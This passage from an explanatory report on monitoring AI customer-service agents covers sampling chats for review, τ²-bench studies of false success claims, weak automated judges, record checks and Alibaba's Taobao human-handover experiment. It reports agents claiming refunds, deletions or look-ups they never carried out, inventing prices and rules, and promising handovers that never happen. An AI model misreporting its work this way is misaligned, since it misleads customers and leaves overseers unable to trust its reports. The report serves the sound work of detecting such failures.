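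Some cases can't occur in the first week. If a new referral offer pays a bonus 30 days after a friend signs up, nobody can complain about a late bonus that week. A shop that launches in March will see no Christmas returns until December. While a case can't occur, its p in the formula is zero, so the shop has no chance of meeting it whether it reads 300 conversations or 30,000. The shop will need to read more conversations when an offer changes or a new season begins. Stoianov and colleagues caution that an eight-day trial and about five weeks of monitoring don't show how the agent will cope with later changes in requests, rules or systems.

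### Random samples and chosen samples

If a reviewer has only an hour and reads 12 random chats, 11 of them may be fine, so it seems better to pick conversations that are likely to contain trouble. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) tested this on recorded conversations between AI agents and simulated airline and shop customers. They drew 100 conversations in each of three ways. Three annotators, who didn't know how each conversation had been chosen, judged whether it would help a developer improve the agent.

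| How the 100 conversations were chosen | Failed | Useful to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37 | 54% |
| At least 10 customer messages | 70 | 74% |
| Warning signs such as rephrased questions, repeated tool calls or requests for a person | 52 | 82% |

The agents failed in 70% of the conversations chosen by length, nearly twice the 37% in the random sample. Choosing by length therefore found more failures but overstated how often the agents failed overall. The third sample was more useful than the second despite containing fewer failures, partly because the annotators also learned from successful conversations. Real customers may give different signs from simulated ones, for instance by leaving.

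Each way of choosing finds some faults and leaves others out.

| The shop chooses by | What it is likely to find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Answers that customers knew were wrong | Wrong answers that they believed |
| Handover | Requests the agent couldn't complete | Cases it should have handed over but kept |
| Topic, such as injuries | Serious mistakes in a known area of risk | Problems on topics nobody thought to list |
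| Sum of money | Single expensive errors | A $4 error repeated 5,000 times |

Another weakness of complaints is that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, according to Anthropic's advice on testing agents. Similarly, Husain and Shankar (2025) note in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that using a model to flag likely failures favours the kinds of failure it can already detect.

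Even a well-chosen sample can miss most of the errors, as an example from another field shows. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system of the same name that extracts data from reports of clinical trials. Its review queue contained 15.6% of the entries and 40% of the errors, so a reviewer who checked only the queue would have missed the other 60%. Checking the queue was still a better use of a reviewer's time than checking the same number of entries at random. It raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, while random checking raised it only to 93.00%.

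An operator can still estimate the overall error rate from a chosen sample, but only if it also reads some of the other conversations and corrects for the unequal selection. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 chats in a day led to a complaint or a handover, and the quality lead reads 50 of these and 50 of the other 900.

| | Chats that day | Chats read | Failures found | Estimated failures that day |
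|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint or handover | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| All others | 900 | 50 | 2 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 22 | 76 |

She found 22 failures in the 100 chats she read, 20 in the first group and 2 in the second. A failure rate of 22% would be too high, because she read a larger share of the first group, where failures were more common. Each chat she read from that group stands for 2 chats, and each from the second stands for 18, so the estimate is 20 × 2 + 2 × 18 = 76 failures in 1,000 chats, or 7.6%. Almost half of those 76 are in chats that gave no sign of trouble.

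To do this sum, she has to know each chat's chance of being selected. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a study of AI agents on workplace tasks, deliberately reads more failed runs than successful ones, so it records every run's chance of selection. If the quality lead had read only complaints and handovers, weighting could not have accounted for the other 36 failures, because those chats would have had no chance of selection.

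The estimate of 36 failures is shaky because it rests on two failures in 50 chats. The 95% range runs from about 4 to about 120. To get a reliable overall rate, the shop has to read many more ordinary chats, most of which will contain nothing wrong.

Husain and Shankar recommend exploring broadly at first, then using warning signs to choose more of the conversations as the team learns what goes wrong, while keeping some random ones in every batch. For the shop, this could mean reading 300 random chats on the first day, then 100 random chats and 50 chosen by warning signs each week. It should keep the two groups separate and calculate its failure rate from the random chats only.

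## Simulated airline and shop agents: when the AI says a task is done and it is not

Even in a well-chosen sample, a reviewer can easily overlook a false success. In an example from Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database shows no change. Advani measures how often such false claims occur in simulated customer service. Simulations suit this question because the researcher knows what the database should contain at the end.

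### How τ²-bench works

Advani's main data come from τ²-bench, a public test by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, describe its three settings: an airline, an online shop and a phone company. One airline task goes like this:

1. A language model plays the customer. Its script says that she has booked a flight to Los Angeles and wants to go to San Francisco instead. If the airline can't change the ticket, she wants to cancel it and book again.
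2. The agent, a second language model, has the airline's written policy. It forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows customers to cancel them only within 24 hours of booking.
3. The agent looks up the reservation with a tool and finds a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours ago. It should therefore cancel the ticket and book a new flight.
4. After the chat, a program compares the airline's database with the one that the correct actions would have produced.

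An agent that writes "You're now flying to San Francisco" without changing the reservation fails, because the old reservation is still in the database. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the agent in the airline and shop tasks must also tell the customer certain facts, so a run can fail even when the database is correct.

At the phone company, the customer can act too. She has a simulated phone and 30 tools for tasks such as checking the signal or switching off airplane mode. A program then checks whether the service works.

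### One run in ten

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families from the benchmark's public leaderboard and sorted the 1,730 failures by the agent's last message. A failure counted as a false success if that message included a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set", and as an honest failure if it included "I cannot" or a transfer to a person. Failures with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

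| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False success, as a share of failures | Honest failure, as a share of failures | False success, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 9.8% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 10.4% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 0.4% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In the airline tasks, 45% of the 393 failed runs is about 177 runs, or 9.8% of all 1,797. The agents succeeded in 78% of airline runs. If every successful run also ended with a confident message, about one in nine such messages from the airline and shop agents would have been wrong.

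False successes made up 13% of failures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, the model often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

One in ten is probably too high a figure for literally false claims, because Advani's labels are based on the wording of the last message. For example, an agent might cancel the right booking, charge the wrong card for the new one and truthfully report the cancellation. This would count as a false success because the run failed and the message sounded confident. Human labels for 200 of the failures matched the word patterns in 91.5% of cases, but they described only how the agent ended the chat and left out ambiguous cases.

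The benchmark's answer keys also contain errors. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that errors in the original version capped scores at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop, and that the errors persisted in τ²-bench. One key required the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate that the airline's policy ruled out. An agent that followed the policy would fail, and if its last message sounded confident, the run would count as a false success. Advani's airline runs had a 78% success rate, which suggests that the ceiling was higher than 70% or that somebody had corrected some of the keys by then. The *Benchmark* page on Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for AI agents, still lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks.

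### Why the phone company's figure is so low

Only 15 of the phone company's failed runs were false successes, plausibly because the customer can check the result. If the agent says that her mobile data works again, she can look at her phone and reply that it doesn't. The agent then has to keep trying or admit that it can't help. The airline's customer, by contrast, can't look up her own reservation.

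Other differences could explain the low figure. Barres and colleagues generated the phone tasks with a program that verified each solution, so wrong answer keys should be rarer. The simulated customers made errors in 16% of phone conversations, compared with 40% of shop conversations. And a phone repair naturally ends with a question about whether the phone works, whereas a refund ends with the agent saying it has made the refund. Advani therefore treats the idea that the customer's ability to check explains the low figure as a hypothesis. A researcher could test this by letting half of the simulated shoppers view their own orders and changing nothing else.

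An operator can try the idea before it is proven. The household shop could have its refund software email the customer whenever it creates a refund. A customer who is promised a refund by the agent but gets no email then has a reason to write again. The email must come from the refund software, because the agent could also write a confirmation for a refund that doesn't exist.

### Newer models and other settings

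Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Advani's study or repeated the count with newer models. Repeating the count on τ²-bench would be of limited use, because Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* corrects the old tasks and adds harder ones at a simulated bank, where GPT-5.2 succeeded in about 25% of tasks. Sierra also uses the database to score these tasks, but gives no figure for false success.

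Newer models still make false claims of completion in other kinds of work. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents that operate a computer through its screen, on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent, running on qwen3.7-plus, declared a task complete 331 times and was wrong 64 times. The other, running on a much smaller model, was wrong in more than half of its completion claims, but it also reported failure 142 times, which the stronger agent never did. An operator that upgrades its model may therefore get fewer failures, and those left may be harder to find, although this is only one pair of models.

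An agent that says a task is done may not even have tried to do it. In one task in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its permitted queries before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted them all. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) found that Muse Glimmer 30B called no tool in 660 of 1,452 simulated customer-service conversations. In one of them, it announced a look-up or check in seven replies in a row and never ran one. The test software may have discarded the model's tool calls, but the same fault in a live system would mislead customers just as badly.

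Outside simulations, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 user reports in which an agent gave a false account of its own actions, 10.3% of the reports it studied. People post such reports because something went wrong, so this percentage doesn't show how often agents do this overall.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Training may reward a model when it appears to have finished a task, without reliably checking whether it has. On easy tasks, a model that appears to have finished has done the work, but when the work is long or tedious, claiming to have done it takes much less effort than doing it.

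### Why the automated judges missed it

Advani gave about 300 runs to five language models and asked them whether the agent had completed the customer's task. The models could see the tool calls and their results, which usually contained the evidence.

The study scores them by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Pick one false success and one real success at random. The AUROC is the probability that the judge rates the false one as more likely to have failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The best of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than guessing whatever Advani showed it:

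| What the judge received | AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 0.576 |
| The whole run and a checklist | 0.576 |
| The whole run, to go through step by step | 0.590 |
| The run without anything the agent wrote to the customer | 0.605 |
| The whole run and the benchmark's expected actions | 0.632 |
| The run without the agent's last message | 0.640 |

The judges relied too much on confident language. Regardless of what had happened, three of them rated runs less likely to have failed when the agent ended by claiming success (for example, "your refund has been processed") than when it admitted it had not completed the task. The difference was 0.27 to 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

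This can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet still reached only 0.640 when it couldn't see the last message. The question the judges were asked may be part of the problem. Sometimes the agent should refuse a request and change nothing. The benchmark counts this as a success, but a judge may reasonably answer that the agent did not complete what the customer asked for. Errors in the answer keys would also cause correct judgments to be marked wrong. The five judges, which include GPT-4o and o3-mini, are no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones may do better.

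Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated personal apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This supports the finding on false success, because these labels don't depend on anyone's wording. It is weaker evidence about the judges, whose best AUROC was 0.54, because they had to separate false successes from admitted failures. Neither group had completed the task, so even a perfect judge would have had no reason to rate one above the other.

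### A detector that counts words

Advani also trained a detector that counts the words and two-word phrases in the agent's last message, gives more weight to those that are rare across all runs, and learns from labelled examples which combinations go with false success. "Has been", "successfully" and "refund of" were among the most informative terms. On tasks outside its training data, the detector's AUROC was 0.83.

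A typical message to flag would be "Your return has been submitted successfully, and a refund of $54 is on its way." The detector puts the chat near the top of the review queue, and an employee then looks up the order, because the detector can't check whether the return exists.

Suppose 1,000 chats include 70 false successes, about the proportion in Advani's test. If staff check the 100 chats that the detector ranks highest, they find about 50 of the 70, and the other 50 are false alarms. If they check the top 200, they find about 62.

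A new operator should expect lower catch rates than these. They correspond to an AUROC of about 0.91, so they probably come from an easier test in which the detector had already seen other runs of the same tasks. Advani also reports that when each flagged 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of false successes and the best judge found only 13%. But the judge's figures imply that nearly half of its runs were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% could have found only about a fifth of them. The AUROCs are a fairer comparison, at 0.83 for the detector and 0.64 for the judge. Even these favor the detector, because Advani chose the false successes by their confident phrases, while the real successes could end in any way.

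The detector also has to learn each business's vocabulary. When Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised it to 0.83. If one in ten of the household shop's chats were a false success, the shop would have to check about 1,000 chats against its records to find 100. By then it would have a working record check, which is more reliable than a detector.

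### Comparing the chat with the records

Advani did not test human reviewers, but someone who reads only the chat has less information than the judges had. The household shop's weekly review therefore includes the company's records, where reviewers look for different evidence depending on what the AI claimed.

| The agent writes | The reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| "I've refunded $30 for the lamp." | A $30 refund on that order, created during the chat |
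| "The returns desk will call you tomorrow." | A case in the desk's queue, with the customer's phone number |
| "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday." | Thursday's date in the carrier's record at the time of the chat |
| "I've changed your address." | Nothing, because the agent has no tool for this and the claim must be false |

A short program can check every chat first and list those in which the agent mentions a completed refund but the ledger has none. If refunds take a few hours to appear in the ledger, the program should run the next day so that staff don't waste time on false alarms.

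Direct checks of this kind tend to be more accurate than a judge's opinion. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the software's final state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks. A language model that judged from the agent's reasoning, actions and screens agreed on 95. *AJ-Bench* (2026) found that judges also did better when they had access to tools and the agent's working environment, which raised their F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) by an average of 0.13.

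A language model judge may not rely on the records even when it has access to them. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge counted the rows in a database and found strong evidence that the agent had completed its task, but deferred to a note that an expert had found a failure. There is no reason to use a language model for a question that a program can settle from the records.

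An agent can also update the records correctly but break rules or mislead the customer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs that had passed the original benchmark's airline and shop tasks. Between 27% and 78% of these successes, depending on the model and setting, involved a breach such as a forbidden action, an invented rule or a false statement to the customer. GPT-5's success rate in the airline tasks fell from 60% to 44% when such runs no longer counted. Mistral-Large-3 made up prices, confirmation numbers and flight details.

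Cao and colleagues used a GPT-5 judge to find the breaches, giving it the policy, the expected actions and the full transcript. When they checked its 131 airline cases by hand, they confirmed about 94% to 95%. The check measured how often the judge's flags were right, not how many breaches it missed, so it doesn't contradict Advani's result. Like Nubank's tuned judges, the judge also answered narrower questions, such as whether the agent had stated the policy correctly.

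A reviewer therefore needs the chat, the final records and the log of tool calls. In one case from *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the agent told a caller it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one. The log contained one request for a card and no cancellation. A reviewer who saw only that a new card was on order might have passed the call, although the caller could now receive two cards.

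## Alibaba: what happens when a person takes over a failing chat

Checking chats against the company's records finds failures after the customer has left. Handing the chat to a person can help the customer during the conversation, if it happens in time and that person can repair the damage. In August 2024 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested how well people repair failing chats on its shopping site Taobao. Two newer systems, at the British bank NatWest and at Airbnb, illustrate how companies trigger and check handovers.

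### What triggers a handover

Many customers who need a person never ask for one. NatWest built an AI agent for people reporting fraud, scams or disputed payments, some of whom are too upset to ask for anything. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent asks questions and sorts each case into fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, so that the right team receives it. A second language model looks for signs that the chat should stop, for instance that the customer wants to end it or seems vulnerable. It then directs the customer to a better route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team.

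An operator also has to decide what counts as a handover. *SCOPE* (2026) describes an automated check of whether the conversation called for a person and whether the agent's last reply connected the customer with one. The chat passes if both are true or both are false. A live transfer, a support ticket or a statement that a person will get in touch counts as a connection, but a phone number does not. NatWest's phone line might therefore fail the check, although a direct line to the fraud team is far more useful than a general number. The test for a handover also relies only on the text of the reply, so a chat can pass when the agent promises a call but opens no case.

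A trigger can also be too sensitive. In the customer-service system of *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals in the conversation can suggest a handover, but fixed rules decide whether it happens. The rules take into account earlier clarifications and requests for a person, so a single keyword isn't enough to transfer a customer. The system clears this record when the subject changes, so that an old complaint doesn't trigger a handover during an unrelated question. However, a customer who has twice failed to get help with a parcel may have little patience left when she moves on to her refund.

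*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb's researchers rebuilt a support assistant that has millions of conversations a month. A single model used to decide what to do and write the reply, so it could write "an agent can help" without arranging for anyone to help. In the new version, a large model makes the decisions. To hand a conversation to a person, it has to call a tool and give a reason code, a short label for why the customer needs one, so each handover leaves a record of its cause. A smaller model then writes the reply and can't start a handover on its own.

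Airbnb compared the two versions on about 1,300 randomly assigned users each. Offers to connect the customer with a person fell from 9.56% of replies to 2.49%, and transfers after a customer's request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But handovers to staff hardly changed, going from 8.56% to 8.20%. Many of the earlier version's offers had apparently never led to a handover. An operator that counted only the offers in the text would have wrongly concluded that handovers had fallen sharply.

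Zhao and colleagues take the steady rate as evidence that the new version doesn't keep customers away from staff. It is some evidence, but the rate can stay the same even if different customers reach staff. Of the old offers that the new version replaced with an answer, 12.9% concerned check-in or access to the property. An article about key boxes may not help a guest who is locked out at midnight, and the researchers acknowledge that safety-sensitive access problems can need a person even when a help article exists.

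Airbnb has other safeguards against missed handovers. Separate models scan for messages about safety and send them to a person regardless of the main model's output. Customers can ask for a person at any point. A follow-up programme also reviews flagged conversations and contacts the customers, which gives the operator a second chance after a trigger has failed.

### Precision and recall of handovers

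Precision is the share of handovers that were necessary. Recall is the share of necessary handovers that took place. Suppose the household shop reviews 1,000 chats and finds that 100 of them needed a person.

| | Needed a person | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handed over | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Agent kept the chat | 28 | 882 | 910 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The precision is 72 / 90 = 80%, and the recall is 72 / 100 = 72%.

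The shop will soon notice the 18 needless handovers, because each one gives an employee a task the agent could have handled, such as confirming a delivery date. The 28 missed handovers are harder to notice because they are among 910 chats that look finished, and they raise the self-service rate. To find them, somebody has to read chats that the agent kept, and only about 3 in 100 of those are missed handovers.

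Even a person reading the conversation may not recognise a customer's frustration. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024) studied frustration in a working system that books appointments and directs callers. It notes that a frustrated customer may carry on, and that a customer may hang up for a reason unrelated to frustration. The people who labelled the conversations agreed with one another only moderately.

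Too many handovers also harm customers by lengthening the queue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models this with a penalty for delay that can rise faster as the queue grows. If the shop's agent sends 18 needless cases to the returns desk on a Monday morning, a customer with a burnt hand may have to wait behind them.

The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the cost of a wrong action against the cost of a person's time. By this reasoning an agent should hand over when

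chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of a handover

Suppose a handover costs the shop $6 and a wrong delivery date costs it $20. The agent should then hand over if its answer has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. If a customer asks about a smoking heater and a wrong answer could cost $100,000, even a tiny chance of error justifies a handover. Airbnb applies similar reasoning to its safety detector, which it set to catch as many cases as possible even though this causes more false alarms. The rule works only if the agent can estimate its own accuracy reliably, because an overconfident agent will act when it should have handed over.

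In NatWest's tests, precision and recall both exceeded 90%. But the tests used set trigger phrases, and distressed customers may express themselves differently. Precision also depends on how often customers need a handover. Suppose half of the test messages need one, and the model flags 90% of those and 10% of the others, so its precision is 90%. If only 20 of the next 1,000 real customers need a handover, the same model flags 18 of them but also 98 of the other 980. Its precision falls to 18 / 116, or about 16%.

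An automated judge may not help much with upset customers. Ratings from NatWest's judge, which runs on GPT-4.1, matched those of the bank's experts 79% to 92% of the time on yes-or-no questions about things like factual accuracy and compliance. Agreement was only about 60% for empathy and frustration, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Atreya and colleagues therefore suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases.

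Precision and recall also don't measure timing. *Time to Transfer* (2020), an early study of when chatbots should hand a chat over to a person, argues that a slightly early handover isn't a complete mistake. The Taobao experiment suggests that a late one can be much worse.

### How Alibaba set up the experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reports the experiment. One of the researchers works at Alibaba. Alibaba developed the AI system in May 2024, so a current model might fail less often or in other ways.

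Taobao had about 38,000 support workers. They were remote, independent gig workers who each handled about three chats at once on average. The AI took only standardised requests, which made up less than 10% of all chats. It identified the problem, asked follow-up questions and followed the same decision trees as the workers.

Every AI chat had one worker who supervised it live and remained responsible for it. Two programs also monitored the chat. One looked for language that suggested frustration, and the other checked whether the customer now wanted something the AI couldn't handle. Either program could transfer the chat to the worker, who could also take over at any time. In either case, the worker then had to finish the chat.

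In an example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for an order but was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. The customer asked again where the money was. A worker took over, found a service fee that the refund had left out, and paid back the rest. The AI was right that a refund had gone through, but it hadn't answered the customer's question.

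Alibaba chose 647 workers at random and used their employee IDs to assign them to two groups. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 workers supervised the AI on suitable chats and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the AI. Neither group had the AI in the first two weeks of August, so the researchers could compare how each group's results changed. For example, if average ratings fell by 0.1 points in the group without the AI and by 0.5 points in the group with it, they would attribute 0.4 points of the fall to the AI.

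The study covers 680,676 chats, apparently including those from the first two weeks. The AI handled only 11,507 of them (1.7%) under supervision, so the comparison between the two groups of workers draws on far more data than the findings on handovers do.

Pay also differed by type of chat. For chats that the AI couldn't take, workers earned a piece rate multiplied by a quality bonus. For chats suited to the AI, their pay depended only on the number of chats, whether the AI or a person did the work. A worker who took over an angry customer's chat from the AI therefore seems to have earned no more for it than one who watched the AI answer a simple question.

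### Faster chats and lower ratings

| Type of chat | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the AI | 16.8% shorter | No clear change (+2.3 points) | −0.412 |
| Left to people | 1.8% shorter | No clear change (+0.2 points) | +0.091 |
| All chats | 3.2% shorter | No clear change (+0.3 points) | No clear change (+0.055) |

A fall of 0.412 is equivalent to about four in ten customers each giving one star less. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, but the share was similar in both groups.

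For chats suited to the AI, the 95% range for the change in repeat contact runs from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of about 5.2, so the AI may have solved problems less well than people did. Repeating the analysis by hour instead of by day gave a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. Repeat contact was already common on Taobao, where 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within a week.

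The better ratings for chats left to people are more surprising. Wang and colleagues suggest that the AI left workers with less to do, so they could pay more attention to their other customers. The activity logs are consistent with this, though the change was small. Workers with the AI spent about 6 seconds less away from each of these chats, while the average time away across all chats was 213 seconds.

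The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out because the AI handled so few chats. If both effects stayed the same, average ratings would start to fall once the AI handled more than about 18% of chats, but this is only a rough guide because the effects would probably change as the AI's share grew. A flat average in a small trial still doesn't prove that an operator can safely give the AI more chats.

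### Four kinds of chat

The researchers then looked at how the AI chats ended. They paired each of 11,069 AI chats with one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start. The chats in each pair were similar in the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's earlier record, among other things.

The study estimates changes in the logarithm of duration and reports them as percentages. This is nearly exact for small changes but misleading for large ones, so the table also gives the converted figures. The 16.8% in the earlier table converts to about 15.5%. All effects are relative to the matched chats.

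| What happened | AI chats | Duration, as reported | Duration, converted | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover: the request exceeded the AI's abilities | 4,879 (44.1%) | +19.1% | +21% | No clear change (+0.4 points) | No clear change (−0.007) |
| Emotional handover: a program detected frustration or doubt | 954 (8.6%) | +40.8% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Takeover by the worker's own choice | 1,362 (12.3%) | +9.5% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
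| No handover | 3,874 (35.0%) | −64.6% | −48% | No clear change (−0.6 points) | −0.858 |

Chats with technical handovers took about a fifth longer, but the customers were as satisfied as those who had dealt with a person throughout. This suggests that customers don't necessarily mind starting with an AI if a person takes over when it can't help.

Emotional handovers had the worst results on all three measures. But chats that nobody took over also received very low ratings, and there were four times as many of these as emotional handovers. When the four effects are weighted by number of chats, chats without a handover account for about two thirds of the total fall in ratings and emotional handovers for less than a fifth, so fixing emotional handovers alone would leave most of the fall in place.

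Repeat contact didn't clearly change in the chats without a handover, so Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the way the AI communicated. They may be right, though some of these customers may also have wanted a person and given up. Neither the worker nor either program started a handover in these chats, so the study can't show how many handovers they missed.

A related experiment at Taobao lends some support to the explanation based on communication. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied an assistant that drafts a diagnosis and a solution for a human worker, who can use, change or ignore them. On average, ratings rose and repeat contact within three days didn't clearly change. Customers in that experiment dealt with a person, whereas in the later one the AI replied to them directly. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only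 suggestive. The drafts made service worse among the workers who had the best ratings beforehand, apparently by disrupting how they divided their time between chats.

### Why emotional handovers went worst

Emotional handovers tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already very dissatisfied. Technical handovers and takeovers by choice came much earlier. The delay in emotional handovers is partly built into the system, since a program that detects frustration can't act until the customer shows some. The worker then has to solve the original problem and calm the customer, who may have to explain everything again.

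The workers also seem to have made less effort in these chats.

| After the worker took over | Technical handover | Worker's own choice | Emotional handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to reply | 20.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Chats in which the worker showed initiative | 58% | 57% | 44% |

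A language model labelled whether the worker showed initiative, for example by offering an explanation without being asked. Its labels also showed that after emotional handovers, workers asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy. The model's labels closely matched those two research assistants gave to 500 chats by hand.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower effort to learned helplessness, where people stop trying because they believe their actions make no difference. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers put in less effort because they know how hard it is to reverse a bad experience.

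Some of these measures are weaker evidence than they appear. The longer the AI talks before the handover, the smaller the worker's share of exchanges, so the 43% mainly confirms that the handover was late. The one-second difference in reply time between emotional and technical handovers could be due to chance. Workers did send about one fewer message and show less initiative, but they also have less time to write when an angry customer leaves early. The study can't show how much of the poor result came from the workers' effort and how much from customers who no longer wanted to listen.

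Chats that workers chose to take over suggest that acting earlier helps. Workers put in about as much effort as after technical handovers, and customers came back slightly less often than those in the matched chats. After emotional handovers, customers came back more often, and the difference between the two groups is too large to be chance. Ratings fell by 0.524 and 0.928 points in the two groups, but these figures come from only 418 and 446 rated chats, including the matched ones, so the difference between them could be chance.

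An operator can also act before anyone is angry. *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, from the Queensland University of Technology, reports that customers are less likely to become aggressive after a chatbot fails if they learned early on that a person was available. The household shop could say in the agent's first message that a person is available. Unlike using a program that looks for frustration, this doesn't depend on detecting who is upset. It may lead to more needless handovers, but at $6 each the shop can afford some.

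### What random assignment supports and what matching adds

Alibaba randomly chose which workers had the AI, so comparing the two groups gives good evidence that the AI system as a whole caused the shorter chats, the lower ratings for chats suited to the AI and the higher ratings for the others. The chats that led to a handover were not chosen randomly, so the results for the four kinds of chat depend on the matching, which can only make chats similar in ways the researchers measured at the start.

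This matters most for emotional handovers. Suppose 100 customers send the same polite first message, and 10 of them have an especially annoying problem. The program that detects frustration will pick out those 10. If the researchers match them with chats that began the same way, only about one of the 10 matched customers will have such a problem. The emotional handovers would look worse than the matched chats even if the AI had done as well as a person. The fall of 0.928 points may therefore overstate the harm of a late handover.

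For chats without a handover, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. Neither the programs nor the worker detected a problem in these chats, so they were probably easier than average. Customers still rated them 0.858 points lower than the matched chats, so the AI may have lowered ratings by even more than that.

Voluntary takeovers are also hard to interpret because workers may have chosen chats where they thought they could still help, which would explain part of the better results. Alibaba could test the value of earlier takeovers by making its frustration-detection program more sensitive in a random half of AI chats and comparing all the chats in that half with all the chats in the other.

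Alibaba's records also don't show whether a worker took over a chat because of a technical problem or an upset customer. The researchers read chats and concluded that both occurred, but they couldn't compare early and late takeovers of chats with frustrated customers. They could have done so if workers had chosen a reason code from a short list when they took over, as Airbnb's AI has to, although the workers' choice of chats would still have affected the result.

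Pay is another possible explanation for the 0.412-point fall in ratings. The description of the pay rules suggests that, for chats suited to the AI, workers in both groups were paid only by the number of chats. If so, both groups had the same incentive, and pay can't by itself explain the fall. But if workers without the AI still earned the quality bonus on these chats, pay may explain part of it.

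Pay could also have influenced how workers divided their effort. Time spent with other customers could improve their bonus, but helping an angry customer from an AI chat earned them nothing extra. This would fit both their limited success in rescuing AI chats and the better ratings on chats left to people. But the pay was the same after technical handovers, where workers made more effort, so pay can't be the whole explanation.

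Customers may also have blamed the worker for what the AI did. They gave one rating for the entire chat, so a worker who handled the problem very well might still get only two stars. That could explain the low ratings after emotional handovers, but not why these customers also came back more often.

Some customers may not have believed that a person had taken over. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes an experiment at another company, with 138 support employees and more than 250,000 conversations. When an employee with AI suggestions replied very quickly after a bot had failed, customers suspected they were still talking to the bot. Slower replies improved their mood. Reply speed can't explain the Taobao results, since workers replied no faster after emotional handovers than after others. Still, a worker could begin with a name and a sentence that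 shows they understand the problem, such as "I can see that you paid 653 and got back 598".

### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

An operator can have some employees only supervise the AI, or have everyone combine supervision with ordinary chats. All the Taobao workers who had the AI did both kinds of work, so the experiment provides evidence only on mixed roles. It is still reasonable to guess that specialists would have benefits.

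A specialist has no other customers to distract her, so she may notice sooner that a chat is going wrong. Taobao's workers had about three chats open at once and took over only 12.3% of the matched AI chats by choice. A worker typing a refund in one chat can easily miss a customer losing patience in another. Wang and colleagues think specialists might also be more willing to step in, which would matter most where customers often get frustrated or a late takeover is expensive.

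But specialists would deal mainly with customers whom the AI has already failed. Lu asked of such a job, "who wants that?", and suggested extra training, incentives and recognition. In *When AI Gets Smarter, Agents Get Burnout*, Forrester analyst Pasto (2026) likewise argues that automation leaves support staff with the most difficult and emotional cases, which many of them find draining. This is his opinion, not an experimental result.

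Specialists may also lose touch with ordinary customer problems and so lose some of the skill they need to take over chats. Research on automation has examined this risk in other jobs. An operator that separates the two roles might lose the improvement Taobao saw in chats left to people, because the employees who handle those chats would no longer have an AI doing part of their work.

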